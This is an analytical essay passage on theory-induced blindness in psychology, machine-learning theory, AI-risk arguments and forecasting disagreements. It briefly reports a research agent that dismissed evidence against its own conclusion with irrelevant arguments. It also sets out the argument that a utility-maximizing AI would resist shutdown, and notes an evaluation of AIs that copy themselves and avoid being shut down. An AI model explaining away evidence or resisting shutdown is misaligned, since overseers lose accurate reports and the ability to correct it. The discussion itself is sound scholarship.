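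Greenwald (2012), in *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method*, denied ever wanting research without theory. He also doubted that rival theorists correct one another. He listed 13 controversies in cognitive and social psychology, with an average age of 44 years, and found a publication that had settled only one of them. When one side published a supposedly decisive experiment, the other usually explained it away by calling it flawed, although some of the experiments may really have been flawed. His list also overstates the problem, because he chose prominent controversies, and a dispute that researchers settle quickly has less time to become prominent.

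### A gorilla in the data

In a famous experiment, about half of the viewers counting passes in a basketball video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, adapted the experiment to data analysis. They gave students invented figures for the body mass index and one day's step count of 1,786 people. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and say what else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what they concluded. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a waving gorilla.

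Yanai and Lercher reported that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Of the 14 students without a hypothesis, 9 found it (64 percent), compared with 5 of the 19 with one (26 percent), so those without one were about two and a half times as likely to find it. The sample is also very small. Wagenmakers and Gronau, in *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, calculated that the results were about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes students miss the gorilla as if it makes no difference. Someone who started out undecided should end up about 86 percent confident that it does make them miss the gorilla, which is well short of proof.

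In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) objected that the gorilla has nothing to do with health, so missing it is no more a scientific failure than it is for a meteorologist to miss a gorilla-shaped cloud. They compared the design to a magician's misdirection and argued that nobody can explore data without some expectation of what might matter. Yanai and Lercher answered in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that they had meant their study as a homage to the basketball experiment. A stronger reply would have been that a gorilla in the data proves somebody made the data up, so a student who misses it will report averages and correlations from fake data.

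Still, the students had been assigned the hypotheses and had no reason to believe them. The experiment tests whether people overlook things, but these students probably did so because they could answer the questions without drawing a graph. They were more like Kahneman's economists, whose theory gave them no reason to record what a person already had, than like a scholar attached to a theory.

### AI models that miss anomalies

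*Your AI can't see gorillas*, a February 2025 blog post, reports that language models given the same dataset did not notice the gorilla in it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases in which a patient had both a lung nodule and a second, dangerous condition. When asked to report all significant findings, four models mentioned the second condition almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second condition in 8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent. As with Yanai and Lercher's students, a narrow assignment caused the omissions, not a theory.

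A closer parallel to Kahneman's idea comes from Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, where the models' own theories guided their search. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to discover an equation by proposing candidates and choosing two new measurements in each of 12 rounds. The true curve had a narrow peak covering 7 percent of the range of one variable, and none of the starting data fell inside it. Someone choosing at random would miss the peak with each measurement 93 percent of the time, and would therefore hit it at least once in 24 measurements with a probability of

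1 − 0.93²⁴ ≈ 0.82

Sonnet hit it in only 19 of 32 trials and GPT in one. Sonnet found the right equation in seven trials and GPT in none.

The models did worse than chance partly because they used the standard scientific strategy of measuring where the leading theories disagree. All their leading equations were smooth curves that differed slightly at one end of the range and agreed in the gap where the peak was, so comparing them gave no reason to look there. GPT followed the strategy more closely and did worse. Economists who compared different curves for the utility of wealth were in a similar position. Every such curve implies that Anthony and Betty will make the same choice, so a test designed to decide between the curves would never have involved asking them.

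The models overlooked the evidence without being reluctant to change their minds. In a larger set of trials, a strong signal from the peak led Sonnet to add a peak to its best equation in 16 of 19 cases, and it always found the right equation after measuring three or more points across the peak. The theories do not explain the whole failure, because both models also chose whole numbers for about four fifths of their measurements, and neither ever hit a peak that lay between two whole numbers. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also treats the choice of what to test as a source of confirmation bias in language models, separate from how they interpret evidence.

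AI models can explain evidence away too. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, running on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, that used artificial data it had created to conclude that no method could exceed 85 percent accuracy. An earlier version of its own test had reached 100 percent. The agent wrote in its notes that the data were plausibly harder than real data, but then dismissed this explanation with three irrelevant arguments. This is only one case, but it fits the second part of Kahneman's definition quite well.

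### Scientists and language models revise their theories

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) used Kahneman's term in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They suspected that language models might be less attached to their theories than scientists are. Thirteen professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models considered 13 features of academic papers, such as the field and the estimated share of female authors. They predicted which features, and which pairs of features, would best indicate that a paper discussed racial inequality, and did the same for gender inequality. They also wrote theories to explain their predictions. Then they saw the results of a statistical analysis of tens of thousands of papers and could revise their theories.

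To measure revision, Li and colleagues used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of 3,072 numbers. They compared the lists for each theory before and after revision, with 0 meaning no change. The average revision was 0.102 for the humans and 0.145 for the models, 42 percent more. Li and colleagues suggested that readily discarding their theories had helped the models avoid theory-induced blindness.

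But a person who notices flaws should revise a bad theory more than a good one. Li and colleagues scored the error in each set of predictions so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. Among the humans, each additional point of error went with 0.105 more revision. Among the models the figure was 0.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their regression implies roughly these amounts of revision, apart from small adjustments for the task that are the same for both groups:

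| Error in the original predictions | Revision by humans | Revision by models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

When their predictions had been no better than chance, humans revised their theories almost as much as the models did. The gap was widest for the theories that had predicted best and so needed the least revision. If a model rewrites a good theory about as much as a useless one, its revisions are not evidence that it can distinguish between them. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the models may simply have written a new text in response to a longer prompt. The models' theories also became more elaborate. For racial inequality, their average length rose from 273 to 320 words and their average number of causal links from 6.6 to 8.3, while the human theories showed no significant change in complexity. Raters who did not know who had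 written the theories rated the humans' revised versions higher than the originals, but rated the models' theories about the same before and after revision.

The comparison between humans and models has weaknesses that could favor either side. Li and colleagues had not planned the analysis of error and revision in advance. Their measure could miss a real change of mind, since replacing "more" with "less" can reverse a theory while barely changing the meaning score. The models made similar predictions to one another, so their errors varied less, which made a trend harder to detect. The humans may also have been tired, since the survey took 2.69 hours on average, and revision was optional. But tiredness alone would not explain why they made larger changes to the theories that had failed.

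Humans and models did share one failure that looks like overlooking. The estimated share of female authors was among the strongest predictors of whether a paper discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 participants chose it. Just 6 chose the share of Asian authors as a predictor of whether a paper discussed gender, where it was equally prominent. Most participants seem to have assumed that a theory about race or gender needs variables about that same topic.

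Li and colleagues argued that their test of whether people revise their theories was conservative, because scientists would find it harder to give up published theories on which they had built their careers. That is plausible, but it assumes the effect Kahneman described. The participants had held their theories for only hours and had not used them to think about anything else. They also didn't have to discover the contrary evidence. The researchers showed it to them and asked whether they wanted to change anything, which nobody did for the psychologists who spent decades on the sleeper effect.

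## AI research and arguments about AI risk

Machine-learning researchers taught one theory for decades while published evidence against it already existed. Li and colleagues used Kahneman's term, but applying it to this theory, or to the arguments about AI risk discussed below, is an interpretation.

### Overfitting

Training a machine-learning model adjusts numbers in it, called parameters, so that its answers fit a set of examples. According to the textbook account, a model with too few parameters misses real patterns, while one with too many overfits, meaning that it also fits the accidents of its particular examples and then predicts badly on new ones. A graph of the error on new examples against the number of parameters should therefore be U-shaped, with the best model at the bottom.

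The account has some mathematical support. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, gives a standard bound for a model that could take any of |*H*| different forms and learns from *m* examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(ln |*H*| + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m*]

For a neural network with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images, ln |*H*| would be about 1.14 million and the square root about 3.4, even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. But as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the classical theorems do not rule out complex models that predict well. Statisticians added the intuition that such models will usually predict badly. Kahneman thought that a theory's errors usually lie in assumptions of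 this kind.

In 1992, Stuart Geman and two colleagues divided a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the truth, and variance, which is how much its answers change when it learns from different examples. They expected larger networks to have less bias and more variance. But when they tested networks on handwritten digits, variance fell over roughly the upper two thirds of the range of sizes. They wrote that "the basic trend is what we expect" and suggested that the drop came from "convergence issues", meaning that training had not settled, and perhaps from stopping training early. This is a clear case of explaining away contrary evidence. The explanation was plausible, since networks were hard to train in 1992, but they had not tested it. Neal later tested the claim on several datasets and found that both bias and variance could fall as networks grew.

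By the mid-2010s nobody could overlook the conflict, because the best image classifiers were networks with tens of millions of parameters. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay, theorists were cautiously optimistic that they could show these networks were simple in some sense after all. They assumed that a good explanation existed, as in Kahneman's definition of theory-induced blindness, but they also looked for it, which is ordinary research.

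Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the usual form of this search could not succeed. They trained the same network twice on photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with random ones.

| Labels used in training | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% |
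| Random | 100% | 10% |

With random labels there is nothing to learn, so the network must have memorized them, and it did no better than chance on new images. A measure of simplicity that depends only on the network and the training procedure is the same in both rows, so it cannot explain why the network predicts well in one and not the other.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, then extended the U-shaped curve to larger models. In one experiment, they trained a model to recognize digits using 10,000 images. As they added parameters, the error on new images fell and then rose, as the textbook theory predicts. At 10,000 parameters, just enough to fit every training image, the model was useless. Beyond that point the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum, a pattern they called double descent.

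Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that a model with barely enough parameters has only one way to fit the examples, however contorted, while a larger model has many ways and can use a smoother one. Suppose a model must give the answer 1 for an example whose only feature has a value of 0.1. It has to multiply the feature by 10, which also multiplies any error in the feature by 10. If the example has a second feature, with a value of 1, many pairs of weights give the right answer. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.1 and 0.99, and neither weight magnifies errors. Belkin and colleagues had their simpler models choose the smallest weights in this way, and they conjectured that the usual training methods push neural networks in the same direction.

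They also suggested why researchers might have missed the second descent. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Those who used richer models added penalties for complexity, which flatten the peak in the middle of the curve. People who train networks usually stop once the error on held-out examples stops improving, which also hides the peak. These precautions are sensible if you believe in the U-shaped curve, but they keep you from seeing where it is wrong. Economists similarly missed the flaw in their theory because they left a person's current position out of their diagrams.

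*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traced the pattern back to an experiment with artificial data that Vallet and colleagues published in 1989. Opper and colleagues derived part of it mathematically soon afterwards, and in 2000 Robert Duin found very similar curves in real data. Loog and colleagues therefore rejected the suggestion that researchers had overlooked double descent. But much of the early work appeared in physics journals, and textbooks continued to present the U-shaped curve without the exception. Many textbook readers may therefore have overlooked double descent, even though some people who studied learning machines knew about it.

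*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that researchers never needed a new theory, because a decades-old one could already account for these results. That theory replaces ln |*H*| in the bound with ln(1/*P*), where *P* is the weight one gives a model before seeing the data. If models that compress to smaller files get more weight, a model that compresses to *C* bits has a ln(1/*P*) of roughly *C* ln 2. With 50,000 training images, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits should have an error at most about 26 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories needs at least 166,000 bits, which makes the square root larger than 1. The bound can therefore distinguish the two rows of Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Wilson reports that, with 95 percent probability, a bound of this type guaranteed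 an error of at most 16.6 percent on the same set of photographs for a network with millions of parameters.

If Wilson is right, researchers were attached to one theory when the literature already contained a better one, much as economists neglected Markowitz. Wilson concedes that the older frameworks "must not have been broadly known". But his examples of useful bounds for neural networks date from 2017 or later, so a researcher in 2010 would have found the better theory much less impressive than it looks now.

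The replacement may also have a blind spot. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the new bounds are useful only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible, and that no theorem explains why real data should allow this. They argue that calling the preference for such models "simplicity" makes a large assumption look like a familiar principle. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that overfitting harms diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, in cases where the earlier results would suggest it is harmless. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a complete theory of double descent "remains elusive".

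### Expected utility as a model of advanced AI

Expected utility theory is also used in arguments about AI. Economists had defended it as an account of rational choice, and some AI researchers expect a sufficiently capable machine to be rational in that sense. Kahneman's evidence against the theory concerns how people make choices, and a machine may not make them the same way.

One argument about AI risk starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds A, a trader can offer it C for a cent, then B for another cent, then A for a third. The agent ends up where it started, three cents poorer. According to the argument, a capable agent would avoid such losses, and an agent that avoids all of them must act as if it were maximizing expected utility. This matters for safety because an agent that maximizes almost any function of future outcomes has a reason to resist being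 switched off. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) concluded that the argument fails but that the way it fails is instructive.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that equals 1 if it twitches exactly as it does and 0 otherwise. So the claim that an agent maximizes utility predicts nothing until somebody specifies what the utility depends on. Economists had a similar argument over whether utility depends on levels of wealth or on the income from a bet.

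In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can avoid losses without maximizing utility. An agent might have no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still have none after the Paris salary rises by $1,000. No utility function can represent this, because if the two jobs had equal utility, the extra $1,000 would make the agent prefer Paris. Such an agent might swap the better-paid Paris job for Rome and then Rome for the original Paris job, but it can prevent this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues also criticize utility maximization as a standard for humans and AI, and argue that a single utility scale neglects the possibility that some human values cannot be compared.

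The best evidence on the other side comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looked for a utility scale that would reproduce the choices. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, gave answers that fitted a single scale better, and came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. This counts in favor of the theory because nobody had designed the models to do it.

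However, the models were only answering questions, and inconsistent answers had no consequences for them. They also had to pick one outcome from each pair, even if they had no preference. The result is still informative, because a single scale should have fitted their choices less well if missing preferences were common. But allowing the models to decline would have tested Thornley's point more directly.

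AI researchers have not forgotten Kahneman and Tversky's objection that Bernoulli left out the reference point. In *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues used one to train language models on answers that people had marked as good or bad. Their method measures how much more likely the new model is than the original to give a certain answer, then compares this with a reference point based on how far the new model has drifted from the original overall. It can weigh bad answers more heavily than good ones, as loss aversion would suggest, and it matched or beat a leading method that needs people to compare pairs of answers. The reference point belongs to a model of human judgment, so the result does not show that AI agents will judge outcomes as gains and losses.

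It is hard to say that anyone in this debate overlooked a flaw, since critics published their objections and defenders answered them. It is also unclear who holds the theory in its strict form. In *Foom and Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, seems to expect such an AI to care only about consequences by default. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky never says this in the writings Byrnes linked to. People who use the theory as a rough model of a very capable agent may be keeping it because they have no better one. Because no superintelligent agent exists, critics cannot point to a choice by one that contradicts the theory, though they can show that the argument for it is invalid.

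### Skeptics and worriers

Kahneman's remedy for stubborn disputes was adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree in advance that it is a fair test. He took part in several. In 2001 he and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig published joint experiments on errors in judging probability, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but still disagreed about what the results meant. In a 2022 lecture for the website Edge, he said the adversaries usually ended up on friendlier terms but hardly ever changed their minds.

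A year later he published an exception. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year, and in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together, with Mellers again as arbiter, and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. Kahneman and Deaton's questions detected unhappiness well but could not distinguish the happy from the very happy, because most people gave the happiest possible answers. The collaboration worked because the two sides could trace their disagreement to a specific measurement.

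The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried the method on AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried group were experts in the field, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks, the participants read and discussed each other's arguments and estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible collapse by 2100.

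| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The institute found little evidence that the disagreement came from misunderstanding or inattention. The groups' predictions up to 2030 were fairly similar, and they differed mainly about the longer term and about what to assume by default. The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The worried group thought that building something more intelligent than humans was dangerous unless shown otherwise. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years. The skeptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent.

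The institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups by only about 1 point.

That figure makes the skeptics look less open to evidence than they may be. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.12 percent and thinks a warning sign has a 10 percent chance of appearing. If seeing the sign would raise her estimate to 1 percent, not seeing it should lower her estimate to about 0.02 percent, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.12. Seeing the sign would multiply her estimate by about eight but still leave her 19 points below someone at 20 percent. A gap in percentage points is a poor measure of how much a skeptic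 has responded to evidence.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. In 2025 the institute scored the predictions that had come due from a larger tournament it ran in 2022, before this study. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and AI experts had put it at 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. However, the institute found no clear link between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and how worried they were about extinction.

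The writer Benjamin Todd scored a further 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

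A single wrong forecast does not show that a forecaster failed to revise a theory. But forecasters who had revised their theories enough after the first surprises should then have guessed too high about as often as too low, and most still guessed too low. The earlier surprises were widely reported, so forecasters seem more likely to have explained them away than overlooked them, perhaps by treating each one as a special case. Alternatively, they may have raised their expectations substantially each time while progress accelerated even faster. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

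The scores also do not settle the argument about risk. A worrier can call a skeptic blind for treating every advance as ordinary technology, and the skeptic can reply that the worrier treats every year without a catastrophe as a postponement. Either accusation would be just as easy to make if it were false. Kahneman's charge against Bernoulli had more force because he could name a pair of choices, Anthony's and Betty's, that no single utility curve could produce. Zhang and colleagues could likewise point to a network that had memorized random labels. Anyone who uses the term against an opponent in the AI debate needs an observation that the opponent's theory rules out. A 94 percent score on FrontierMath counts as such an observation against people who had predicted slow progress in mathematics, but not against a skeptic who expected rapid progress and still thinks extinction unlikely.
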